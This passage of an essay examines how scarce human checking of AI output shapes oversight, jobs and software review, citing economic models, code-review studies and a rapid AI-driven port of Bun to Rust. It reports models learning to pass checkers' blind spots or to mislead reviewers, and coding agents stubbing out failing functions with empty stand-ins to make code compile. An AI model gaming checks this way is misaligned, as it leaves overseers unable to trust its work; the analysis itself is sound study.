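Now suppose both checkers use the same model, and 80 of the 1,000 faults are of a kind that it cannot detect. Both checkers miss those 80, and adding more copies of the model would not help. Each checker also misses 20 of the other 920 by chance. The chance that both miss any one of the 920 is (20/920)², so on average less than one of them gets past both. In total, about 80 faults get through, eight times as many as before, although each checker is as accurate as in the first case.

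More generally, if each checker misses a share p of the faults and their misses have a correlation ρ (0 for independent, 1 for identical), the share that both miss is

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

In the second case p is 0.1 and ρ is about 0.78. A company that measured only p would see no difference between the two pairs of checkers.

Training can make this worse. If developers train a model on the checkers' verdicts, it learns to avoid the faults they catch but is still rewarded for work with faults they all miss. Over time, a growing share of the remaining faults could be ones that every checker misses. Wen and colleagues found something similar with human checkers. The trained programs had learned to pass the tests those people usually ran.

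Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes. Carro and colleagues tested panels of seven AI judges after giving some of them false beliefs about the topic. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% when the judges were a mix of models with different personas. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%, a drop that could be chance. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. Going from three judges to seven brought no significant gain in either kind of panel. The experiment shows that agreement can come from conformity, but it didn't measure how much different models' ordinary mistakes overlap. Separately built systems can share a weakness. The leading Go programs, for example, were all vulnerable to the same trick.

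Companies can also have AI checkers pass uncertain cases to people. If the checkers settle nine cases in ten, one reviewer can cover ten times as much work. This fails when a checker is confident and wrong, because the case never reaches a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026) found such errors and advises against letting any automated judge make consequential decisions alone.

A company could measure how much its checkers' mistakes overlap by planting known faults and counting how many get past all of them. It could also have people review a random sample of the work that every checker approved. Planting faults is cheaper, but planted faults may differ from the ones that training produces. Wen and colleagues tested a detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a model with a planted flaw. It did little better than guessing on their own models, which had learned during ordinary training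 to mislead people.

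## What would happen to jobs if checking became the scarce skill?

An AI system can draft a contract in about a minute for very little money, but a lawyer may still need an hour to check it properly. If AI keeps getting cheaper and lawyers don't get faster, checking will make up a growing share of a contract's cost. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, model an economy in which this happens to most kinds of work. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the work people can.) They expect intelligence to become cheap, so that growth depends on how much AI output people can check and take responsibility for.

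### Two costs and four kinds of work

The model arranges all tasks on a line from 0, the easiest to automate, to 1, the hardest. Having an AI agent do task i costs

c_A(i) = i / K

K combines computing power with the knowledge available to train and guide the agents, so every task becomes cheaper to automate as K grows. Checking the result costs

c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S

Here w is a wage, t(i) is the delay before anyone can tell whether the result was good, and S is the experience people have built up. A compiler reports a programming error within milliseconds, but an investment in a new company may take years to succeed or fail. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often judge early how something will turn out.

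Firms use an agent when its cost, c_A, is below the wage, w. People can afford to check the result when the cost of checking, c_H, is below B, the most anyone will pay for it. These two conditions divide work into four zones.

| | People can afford to check it | People cannot afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **An agent costs less than a worker** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **A worker costs less than an agent** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

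A short program with a good set of tests would probably belong in the safe industrial zone. An agent's ten-year investment plan would fall in the runaway risk zone, because the agent can write it easily but nobody will know for years whether it was sound.

Catalini and colleagues call the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people m_A, and the share that people can afford to check m_H. The measurability gap is m_A − m_H, and the verifiable share is the proportion of tasks that meet both conditions. Suppose agents are cheaper on 70 tasks out of 100, people can afford to check 60, and 45 tasks are in both groups. The gap is then 10 points and the verifiable share is 45%, but people can't afford to check 25 of the tasks that agents do more cheaply. The gap understates the problem because it subtracts the 15 tasks that people can check but agents don't do more cheaply. Catalini and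 colleagues acknowledge this and say the unchecked tasks create the risk.

Catalini and colleagues accept that people can often check a result without knowing how an AI system found it. Opacity makes checking difficult when the only way to judge a result is to follow the reasoning. The formula has no separate term for this difficulty, so a legal argument that takes a month to understand has to count as one with a long delay.

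### What the model proves and what it assumes

Some results follow from the definitions. As K grows, the share of tasks that agents do more cheaply than people rises to 100%, but the verifiable share cannot exceed the share people can afford to check. If that share stayed at 60%, agents would eventually do 40% of all tasks unchecked. The proof is correct, but agents become cheaper at everything because the cost formula lets computing power and knowledge reduce the cost of any task without limit.

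The formula for the cost of checking also includes an expert's wage for the whole delay before the outcome is known. This is questionable, because someone who spends two hours reviewing a business plan normally bills for two hours. Catalini and colleagues justify it by saying that the expert remains responsible for the outcome during that time. That makes sense if she guarantees the plan, but if she only gives advice, the formula exaggerates the cost. The model's conclusion that most long-term work is too expensive to check is therefore partly a result of this assumption.

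They also assume that agents drift away from what people want as the measurability gap grows. In the long run, alignment (how well agents' behaviour matches human intentions, from 0 to 1) settles at

T / (T + η × gap)

where T is the share of human time spent on steering and checking, and η sets how fast agents drift. With T at 0.2, a gap of 0.2 and η equal to 1, alignment settles at 0.5. The algebra is sound, but Catalini and colleagues have no measurement of η.

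AI checkers could make checking less scarce, because their cost also falls as computing power grows. Catalini and colleagues expect shared blind spots to make these checkers unreliable, but the large penalty for this in their model is an assumption. Checkers that made different mistakes would ease the shortage of human reviewers.

The core model takes wages and checking budgets as given, which is its most important limitation for predicting what happens to jobs. Catalini and colleagues still predict that pay for any task with a measurable result will fall towards the cost of the computing power that can do it, however much training the task once required. They expect people to keep work in setting goals, in checking and guaranteeing results, and in services that customers value because a person provides them. These predictions are plausible extensions of the model, but the model doesn't calculate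 how many such jobs there would be or what they would pay.

### Fewer beginners, and experts who train their replacements

Catalini and colleagues expect the supply of good checkers to shrink just as demand for them grows. Many experts learned their trade by doing routine work as juniors. If agents take over that work, fewer people will gain the experience they need to check it later. The model describes this with the equation

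yearly change in S = T_work + T_practice − d × S

Experience, S, settles at (T_work + T_practice) / d, where T_work is the share of time people spend on tasks with measurable results, T_practice is the share they spend on deliberate practice, such as simulations, and d is the rate at which they lose experience. Suppose people spend half their time on measurable tasks, do no deliberate practice, and lose 10% of their experience a year. S then settles at 5. If agents cut the time people spend on measurable tasks to 20%, S falls to 2 and each check costs 2.5 times as much. To keep S at 5, people would have to spend 30% of their time practising.

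This equation leaves out time spent checking, so in the model a lawyer who reviews AI drafts all day learns nothing from them. If checking taught people as much as doing the work, and they spent the freed 30% of their time on it, S would stay at 5. That is probably too optimistic, since someone who has never drafted a contract may not notice what is missing from one. How fast expertise shrinks depends on how much people learn by reviewing.

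Simulated practice could fill some of the gap, and AI could make it cheaper and better. But Catalini and colleagues point out that if a computer can simulate a task perfectly, agents can learn to do it too. Murray, in *Seeing real value from AI depends on being able to verify its outputs*, quotes Catalini as saying "the ladder is breaking" and mentions a fall in employment among young workers in jobs exposed to AI.

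Experts who check AI output may also reduce future demand for their own work. When a lawyer corrects an AI-drafted contract, the software can record the original, the correction and her reason. A developer can train the next model on thousands of these records, and it will then need fewer corrections. Catalini and colleagues call this the codifier's curse. Experts as a group might earn more by keeping their judgements to themselves, but a lawyer who refuses the work loses the fee, and the company can hire someone else with similar experience.

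This feedback is an extension that the core model doesn't include. Its effect on oversight is less clear than its effect on pay. If the lawyers' corrections remove real faults, later contracts need less checking and a shortage of lawyers does less harm. The danger is greatest with rare faults, because they appear in few of the records, so the new AI model may still produce them when fewer lawyers remain who could recognise them.

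Catalini and colleagues also suggest that experts' wages may rise faster with experience than their speed does. Suppose a reviewer with four times the experience works four times as fast but earns eight times as much per hour. Each of her checks costs twice as much, so only firms with a lot at stake will hire her. This is believable, but it conflicts with the earlier result that losing experience makes checks more expensive. Under this wage rule, the same formula would make them cheaper. Which effect is larger depends on how wages respond to the shortage, which the core model leaves out.

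### When a firm gains by skipping the check

Even when enough reviewers are available, a firm may not want to pay them. Suppose a check costs $50, 5% of an AI agent's outputs are faulty, and each fault costs the firm $600. The expected loss from an unchecked output is

0.05 × $600 = $30

The firm saves $20 per output by skipping the check. Now suppose each fault also costs outsiders $1,000, perhaps because customers lose money they can't recover. The expected loss to everyone is

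0.05 × ($600 + $1,000) = $80

The check is now worth making, but the firm has no financial reason to pay for it. The firm would start checking if courts or insurers made it bear more than $400 of the outsiders' $1,000 loss, because its own expected loss would then exceed $50.

This example assumes that a check catches every fault and that correcting one costs nothing extra. If reviewers caught only half the faults, a $50 check would prevent $40 of expected loss, so it would not be worth the cost even to society as a whole. Reviewers would have to catch at least 62.5% of faults to justify the cost.

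Catalini and colleagues make the same argument in general form. A firm sets its checking budget to minimise the combined cost of checking and paying for harm, so a firm that bears more of the harm spends more on checking. They add that checking is partly a public good, since one firm's tests and records of failures can help others. Each firm gets only a small part of that benefit, so it spends too little.

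Liability affects which reviewing jobs exist. Catalini and colleagues expect experts to find work in fields such as healthcare and finance, where mistakes are expensive for whoever makes them, and expect firms elsewhere to leave much AI output unchecked. Some companies might sell guaranteed results instead of software, and compensate customers if the results are wrong. They would need enough money to pay claims, so the best reviewers could end up working for a few large companies.

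### Will people still supply the judgement?

The economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb are more optimistic about the work left for people. They treat human judgement as a complement to AI, which means it becomes more valuable as AI gets cheaper. For example, an AI system may estimate that a mole has a 10% chance of being cancerous, but whether to remove it also depends on how the patient weighs a scar against the risk. As estimates get cheaper, more decisions call for this kind of judgement.

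In their more recent work, as Catalini and colleagues describe it, AI replaces the effort and skill needed to make an improvement, but people still have to notice where one is possible. People can also adapt their judgement to circumstances, whereas a fully automated system has to follow judgements specified in advance. Better tools therefore make flexible judgement more valuable and full automation less likely. Another of their models, "Genius on Demand", is less reassuring for many workers, because AI displaces routine workers and people move to problems at the edge of current knowledge.

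Catalini and colleagues object that agents will learn much of this judgement too. They also argue that good judgement doesn't solve the problem of volume. A manager who needs an hour to assess a report can assess eight in an eight-hour day. A hundred agents that each write one report an hour produce 800 in that time, so she can assess only 1% of them, however good her judgement is.

How long people keep their advantage in judgement depends partly on whether they can say what makes a result good. If they can turn their criteria into a test, AI agents can train on it. A patient's preference about scars is harder to replace with a test because the patient decides what counts as a good outcome, although an AI system might still predict her choice.

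### Who gains when AI works alone

Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, work out wages explicitly. In their model, every job involves a problem, and a person with knowledge z can solve a share z of all problems. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who try the problems first. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who help with the ones the workers can't manage. Each request takes a fraction h of a solver's time, so one solver can support

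n = 1 / (h × (1 − z))

workers with knowledge z.

AI agents can take either role. Suppose h is 0.5 and agents solve 80% of problems on their own. One solver can then support ten agents. If she can solve 90% of problems, she and the agents together solve nine out of ten. Renting the ten agents costs 8, because each could produce 0.8 alone. That leaves 1 for her, slightly more than the 0.9 she would earn working by herself.

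Suppose the agents improve to 85%. She can now support about 13 of them, but she raises the share of problems each can solve by only five percentage points. Her help is worth about 0.67 in total, less than she would earn working alone. An expert who can solve every problem would earn 2 both before and after the improvement, because the larger number of agents exactly offsets the smaller contribution to each. The best experts can therefore do well while people just below them lose their role as helpers.

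More generally, Ide and Talamàs find that the effect depends on what the AI can do:

- If agents know about as much as today's workers, they push some workers into solving harder problems. The most knowledgeable people gain and the least knowledgeable lose.
- If agents know as much as today's solvers, they push some solvers back into routine work. People at both ends of the range gain, while some in the middle lose.
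- If AI can only advise people and can't do jobs alone, the least knowledgeable benefit most, but total output is lower than with agents that work alone.

In the model, workers and agents know when they have failed to solve a problem, and they then ask for help. This leaves out the main difficulty with opaque AI, which is that real agents also produce wrong answers that look right. Nobody asks for help with those, so someone has to look for the errors. Catalini and colleagues focus mostly on these cases, which could create far more reviewing work than Ide and Talamàs's solvers do.

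Ide and Talamàs also assume that there are always more problems worth solving than people and agents can handle, so nobody is unemployed. In *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume, Garicano (2025) drops that assumption and asks what happens when computing power is abundant. If agents can work alone, they take all the available jobs. People who know less than the agents become unemployed, people who know more handle the remaining exceptions, and most of the income goes to whoever owns the opportunities for work. But if every job still needs a human act, such as a decision or acceptance of responsibility, there are more jobs than people, so everyone works. All the income then goes to labour, and wages become more equal because free AI help makes expertise matter less.

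Garicano's example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists, and within a year some AI models beat radiologists on certain tests. Demand and pay for radiologists have since reached record highs. Garicano attributes this to the variety of real cases and to legal liability, which keep a person involved in each case. Prospect reports that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mainly in radiology, and employs 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The clinic may have hired them for other reasons, such as having more patients, but it clearly still needs radiologists while using AI.

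In Garicano's model, opacity also affects whether new jobs for agents appear. They appear only if someone turns a vague need into a task that an AI system can attempt and a customer will pay for. Preparing the task and verifying the result both cost money. If an agent creates 0.8 of value on a task that costs 0.5 to prepare and verify, entrepreneurs keep creating such tasks until computing power becomes scarce again. People then earn wages because their work saves computing power. If opacity raises the cost to 0.9, entrepreneurs stop, and agents that can work alone compete with people for the existing jobs. So when agents are autonomous, more expensive verification can reduce employment even though checking is itself work.

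### Work as the control of AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect much human work to become a matter of directing and controlling AI. People would decide what systems should do, watch how they do it and correct them. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which brought great change without becoming independent actors, and reject treating it like a separate species. In his slides on the paper, Narayanan expects AI's transformative effects to take decades and predicts of labour that "everything will change yet mostly stay the same".

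Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with Catalini and colleagues largely about how quickly AI will transform the world economy. Catalini and colleagues expect this within 12 to 24 months, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades. If it takes decades, universities will have time to train reviewers, firms to redesign junior jobs, and courts to settle who pays for faults. Checking could still be scarce, but higher pay would have time to encourage more people to train for it. If the change came within two years, firms would have roughly the experts they have now.

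The amount of checking needed also depends on how AI systems fail. Kapoor and Narayanan helped write a proposal to measure AI agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability has lagged behind (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). Suppose two agents each get 95% of invoices right. One fails only on invoices in foreign currencies, so an accountant can check just those. The other fails at random, so she has to check every invoice to find the same number of errors.

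*Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises an objection. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to brain work, but it is unclear where they would go if machines replaced brain power too. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer is that people would move to controlling AI, but that is also mostly brain work. These jobs would therefore last only while people improved the results or society insisted on having a person in charge.

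### How opacity can create jobs and then remove them

Opacity can raise or lower demand for labour, as the $50 check shows. Suppose the firm now has to pay for all the harm its faults cause, so each unchecked output costs it $80 on average. Reviewers earn $100 an hour and need half an hour per check. If the firm checks all 1,000 outputs it produces each day, it needs 500 hours of work a day, or about 63 full-time reviewers.

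If the outputs become harder to follow and each check takes 45 minutes, a check costs $75. That is still less than the $80 of loss it prevents, so the firm needs about 94 reviewers. If a check takes an hour, it costs $100, so the firm does better to skip it and all 94 jobs disappear. The firm would also stop checking if checks still took half an hour but reviewers caught only half the faults, since each $50 check would then prevent only $40 of loss. A real firm would cut back more gradually, starting with its least risky outputs.

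A firm that decides not to check an AI's work may also decide not to use it. If each output is worth only $70 to the firm, it won't accept an expected loss of $80 from using the output unchecked, or pay $100 for a check. It might then hire people to do the work, if they can do it cheaply enough. Opacity could then protect jobs that AI would otherwise have taken, but the firm would give up the cheaper output.

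When AI is cheap and plentiful, the deciding condition is whether its output still needs a human act before anyone can use or sell it. It does if a reviewer prevents more loss, for whoever pays her, than her work costs. If p is the fault rate, q is the share of faults she catches, L is the loss per fault that her employer bears and k is the cost of a check, this means

p × q × L > k

A reviewer's job also survives if a law, an insurer or a customer requires a person's approval, regardless of how many errors she catches. If neither condition holds, the AI is autonomous in Garicano's sense, and reviewing jobs go to the few people who can still solve problems it cannot. Opacity tends to lower q and raise k, which weakens the business case for reviewers, but it can also make lawmakers and customers more anxious to have a person approve the result.

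It is uncertain how long such requirements would last. Catalini told Murray that calls to restrict AI to assisting human workers are unlikely to hold because of competitive pressure to use it more fully. The radiologists are a counterexample so far, although they still add medical judgement as well as a signature. If a rule still required approval from reviewers who caught nothing, they would keep their jobs and the firm would keep paying for checks that didn't improve safety.

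## Do reviewers keep up, and do they keep their skills?

Software is a good place to look for a shortage of reviewers, because programmers took up AI early and their tools record who checked what. To change a shared program, a programmer usually submits a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect and comment on before someone merges it into the program.

### Twice the work for each reviewer

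*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times as many as in early 2025, and the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

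The number of active developers had grown too, so the company's total volume was 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of human reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, which doubled the load on each of them. Much of the checking moved to AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
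| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

For every 1,000 pull requests the company used to handle, it now had 3,100. On these percentages, the number that received a written comment from a person rose from 390 to about 650, so people were doing more careful reviewing in total. But the number that no person reviewed rose from 110 to about 990.

Developers chose when to start using AI, so it is uncertain how much of the extra output AI caused. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI multiplied a developer's output by about 1.5, but some of their other methods give much smaller effects. The company gave its engineers unlimited AI tools, so most firms would probably see less change. Whatever the cause of the extra output, the company's reviewers had twice as much to read.

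### What a flat revert rate can hide

Failures did not obviously rise when human review dropped. Developers merged 85% of pull requests, down from 91%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems right. If human reviewers had been catching many serious faults, developers would probably have had to undo more changes once people reviewed less.

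It is much weaker evidence that the code is as good as before. The merge rate depends on how strict the reviewers are, and late in the study the company began to approve some changes automatically. The revert rate depends on two things:

revert rate = share of changes with a fault × share of those faults that someone notices and undoes

The revert rate can stay the same while the share of faulty changes rises. If 4% of changes are faulty and developers undo half of them, the revert rate is 2%. It is still 2% if 8% are faulty and developers undo only a quarter. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and neither does convoluted code that will slow later work. Developers also patch many faults instead of undoing the change. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times at this company, compared with 2.1 times for new features, but He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes were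 for old faults or for new ones that AI had introduced.

The data also fit another possible explanation, that human review had never caught many faults and so the company lost little by cutting it. The company could find out by asking experts to spend several hours reviewing each change in a random sample of those that nobody had commented on.

Public projects show a similar but less uniform pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines pull requests at 224 organisations with AI projects. About 80% of pull requests without visible AI involvement had a human review, and the rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with it. That gap disappears after weighting by contributor, which suggests a few very prolific people account for it. Among "fleet operators" (apparently people who run many AI agents at once), the review rate fell from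 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that most pull requests people made with AI were closed without explicit review. Developers who did not own the code they were changing submitted about two thirds of these pull requests. Their changes went through faster and with less scrutiny than those of core members, although projects normally check outsiders more carefully. Some of the changes may have been too trivial to need a review, but the pattern is worrying if maintainers assume that AI has already checked the code.

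### Much more code, slightly more software

If review holds up work, a large increase in code should produce a smaller increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found this among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. A developer who had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced the following multiples of the usual output:

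| Measure | Multiple |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved bundles of related changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (packaged versions for users) | 1.3 |

So coding activity, measured in commits, rose 180%, while releases rose 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a weak-link model, in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. They estimate that the two have an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. This number measures how easily one can replace the other, with 0 meaning not at all. If both count equally, one stage works like this:

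output = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

A is the work arriving from the earlier stage and H is human effort. Both start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even if A grew without limit, output would rise by only 26%.

Review is one of the human stages, but it can't explain the whole gap. Developers submit a pull request before their colleagues review it, so most of the fall from 17.3 to 2.5 probably has other causes. AI tools may write longer code than people do, and developers may throw much of it away. A team that releases a new version every month may put more into each one. Some of the extra code belongs to experiments that nobody meant to release, and recent adopters may not have had time to finish larger projects. People also still have to decide what is worth building.

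Demand may be another limit. Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they studied, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months did not rise in any of them. Either the extra apps were poor or users had trouble finding them, and the data can't show which.

Merged work nearly doubled at the company He and colleagues studied, while Demirer and colleagues found only 30% more releases. The two measures differ, but the company had also dropped much of its human review. A shortage of reviewers can therefore lead to either delay or less checking, and a firm that counts only finished work will notice the delay but not the reduced checking. The measurability gap that Catalini and colleagues describe can thus widen inside a company whose productivity figures look excellent.

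### Half a million lines in 11 days

Bun runs software written in JavaScript and has over 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, who now works at Anthropic, used an unreleased Claude model to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner (2026) writes in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he was the only engineer in charge, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. The original had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, and the new version was ready to merge after 11 days.

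At an assumed 500 lines an hour, reading about 535,000 lines once would take about 1,070 hours, or more than six months of full-time work. The merge added about a million lines, which would take about a year of full-time work to read. Someone reading day and night for all 11 days would have covered 132,000 lines.

Tests largely took the place of people reading the code. Bun already had a large set of tests written in neither Zig nor Rust, so they could run unchanged on the new version. On one Linux system, some 60,000 tests made almost 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new code only after confirming that the tests were really running and that every test passed on every platform. The Rust compiler also rejects many memory errors that Zig allows. At least two AI reviewers also examined each piece of work. They saw only the changes, not the reasoning behind them, and were told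 to assume that the code was wrong.

The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first translation took about two days. Most of the remaining time went to making the result compile and pass its tests, so even in this rapid rewrite, checking and repair took longer than writing.

Sumner compared much of the old and new code himself, but he mostly supervised the process. When he asked the agents to get the code to compile, they replaced functions that caused errors with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within hours. He could do this without reading every line because he knew what a bad fix looked like.

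The port introduced 19 known faults, all since fixed. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but behaved differently. In one case, a necessary action was inside an assertion, which is a check that something is true. Zig runs assertions in every version of a program, but the Rust equivalent leaves them out of the version users get, so the feature worked for the developers but broke for some users. A person comparing the two programs line by line might easily have missed the fault, as the AI reviewers did.

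Sumner reports that the new version also fixes 128 bugs and that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, has run on it since June. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which supports the second claim. The experiment had unusually good conditions, though. The old program defined what the new one should do, and the tests already existed. The port also kept the old design, so the team could apply what it already knew. A company that asked AI for a new program of the same size would have no earlier version to compare it with and nobody who already knew how it worked.

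### Losing a skill and never learning it

Sumner had spent a year writing the first version of Bun by hand. An engineer who had only supervised agents might not have recognised the empty functions as a problem. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people keep this kind of skill only by practising it, and that AI takes over the work that gives them practice. Better AI could therefore weaken human oversight, because people hand over more work to it and become less able to notice its mistakes.

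Part of the article's evidence concerns attention rather than skill. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots relying on a faulty automated system made errors about 55% of the time, even when they had the information to catch the fault. The pilots still knew how to fly, but they had stopped checking a system that was usually right, a habit researchers call automation bias. An employer can reduce it by giving reviewers more time or planting errors for them to find, but neither will help someone who can't recognise an error after looking closely.

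The article illustrates the loss of skill with a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts and gradually gets worse at noticing what a draft has left out. This is plausible, but the article doesn't measure how fast such a skill fades. Even a modest decline would matter, because a lawyer who goes from catching 90% of faults to catching 80% misses twice as many.

The World Economic Forum article proposes testing whether the overseer could still do the job without AI. This test is too strict for some work, since people can often check an answer they could not have found. It suits contract review better, because a lawyer has to think of a missing clause before she can object to its absence.

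Losing a skill, such as drafting contracts, is a different problem from never learning it. To detect lost skill, researchers would test experienced people without AI before and after a period of using it, and compare them with similar people who had not used it. To detect skill that people never acquired, they would randomly assign beginners to train with or without AI, then test both groups without it. Both studies should also ask people to find faults in AI output, since that is the work they will do. The article suggests regular practice without AI, as pilots practise without autopilot, which could preserve an expert's ability, but a beginner needs to be taught first.

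Output figures can't show whether engineers are building or keeping their skills. He et al. found that AI raised the number of pull requests at every level of seniority, with no significant difference between junior and senior engineers. A junior engineer who submits more AI-written code may have learned a lot from it or almost nothing. He et al. also cite research in which the ability to evaluate and debug AI output remained concentrated among experienced developers, and access to AI widened the gap. Programmers learn how the rest of a program works partly by reviewing changes to it, so those who approve changes without comment may lose some of that knowledge.

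But AI can also speed up learning. The Go professionals who improved by studying with superhuman programs then played without them, so the improvement was in their own skill. He and colleagues also cite studies of writing and customer support in which less experienced workers gained the most from AI, though those gains don't show that the workers could do better without it. A junior lawyer might learn faster by drafting a contract herself and then asking AI to criticise it, and learn less by approving a draft that AI wrote.

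### Fewer first jobs

Beginners can't learn on the job if nobody hires them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used American payroll records covering between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month. They ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or take over, and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Compared with where it would have been if it had kept pace, employment in the exposed jobs was lower by

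1 − 0.89 / 1.10 = 19%

The 19% figure is a gap between two groups, not the share of young workers who lost their jobs. Employers mainly hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing more. Older workers in the same occupations showed no comparable gap, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread job loss across the economy. Employment fell most where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to assist their own work.

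The timing and pattern fit an effect of AI, but they could have other causes. Occupations exposed to AI boomed during the pandemic and had been declining relative to others since mid-2020, although by November 2022 they had only returned to their earlier relative position. SIEPR, a policy research institute at Stanford, reports that other researchers found similar falls in the hiring of exposed young workers in the United States and Britain, beginning in 2022. ChatGPT came out at the end of that November, so any fall before then must have had another cause.

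Exposed jobs employ more graduates, and when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for education, the decline in the most exposed group relative to the least exposed shrank from about 18% to 9%. It isn't clear which figure is better. The adjustment is right if graduates suffered for separate reasons, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect.

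Remote work is the main rival explanation. Companies may avoid hiring beginners for remote jobs because beginners need colleagues nearby to teach them. Many of these jobs are also exposed to AI. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the economists Lambert and Schindler found that accounting for remote work greatly weakened the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same measure to their own data, the 18% decline shrank only to about 15%. They also found slower growth in exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller.

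The disagreement may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements and defined junior workers by role instead of age. The two causes may also work together, since there is some evidence that firms with remote staff were more likely to adopt AI later.

The payroll records come mostly from larger firms, so they don't represent the whole country either. From 2022 to 2024 they show a gap of about 13 percentage points between the most and least exposed young workers, while a large Census Bureau survey shows a gap of about 2 points, which could be chance. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, where people do much of the work that AI can draft. The 19% figure is therefore more believable for offices in those industries than for the economy as a whole.

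The fall in hiring will take years to affect the supply of reviewers. If the usual share of beginners became experts, 11% fewer beginners would eventually mean 11% fewer experts, and each would have to check about 12% more work. At He and colleagues' company, the load on each reviewer doubled within about a year. For now, the growth in AI output puts far more pressure on reviewers than the fall in hiring does.

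## How do economic forecasts treat AI that people may not understand?

Governments that want to know what AI will do to jobs and growth by 2050 have to rely on forecasts. If people can't check much of what AI produces, firms might use AI less, or they might use it anyway and have more failures. Either would affect the whole economy, but a major survey of economists' expectations contains no forecasting question about this problem.

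### What the forecasters had to imagine

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The questionnaire took eight hours on average.

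Respondents first gave probabilities for three scenarios of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- *Slow progress:* AI is a useful assistant. It can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload a dishwasher in some homes.
- *Moderate progress:* AI can handle almost all programming jobs of up to five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere a human driver can.
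- *Rapid progress:* AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. No freelance programmer or paralegal can outperform it, and it can compress years of research into months or days.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%. They then forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050, once based on their overall expectations (the unconditional forecast) and once for each scenario, assuming it came true.

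### Large changes, and a very wide range

The labour force participation rate is the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6% in January 2025. Economists' median forecasts for 2050 were:

| | Unconditional | Under rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| Labour force participation | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Yearly economic growth | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Wealth held by the richest 10% of households | 75% | 80% |

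Part of the fall in participation comes from an ageing population. Economists expected participation to be 59.2% in 2050 under slow progress, 4.2 points higher than under rapid progress. With about 270 million Americans aged 16 and over, 4.2 points is about 11 million people, which Karger and colleagues round down to 10 million jobs lost to AI. They acknowledge that a world with rapid progress would probably differ from a slow one in other ways too, so AI may not explain the whole gap.

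Respondents were much less certain than the medians alone suggest. They also gave a low figure, with a 10% chance that the true value would fall below it, and a high figure, with a 10% chance that the true value would fall above it. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), a summary by the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the survey, gives the economists' typical range for 2050 under rapid progress as 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation and 1% to 7% for growth. Given today's population, participation of 61% would keep almost as many adults in the labour force as now, while 45.5% would mean about 45 million fewer.

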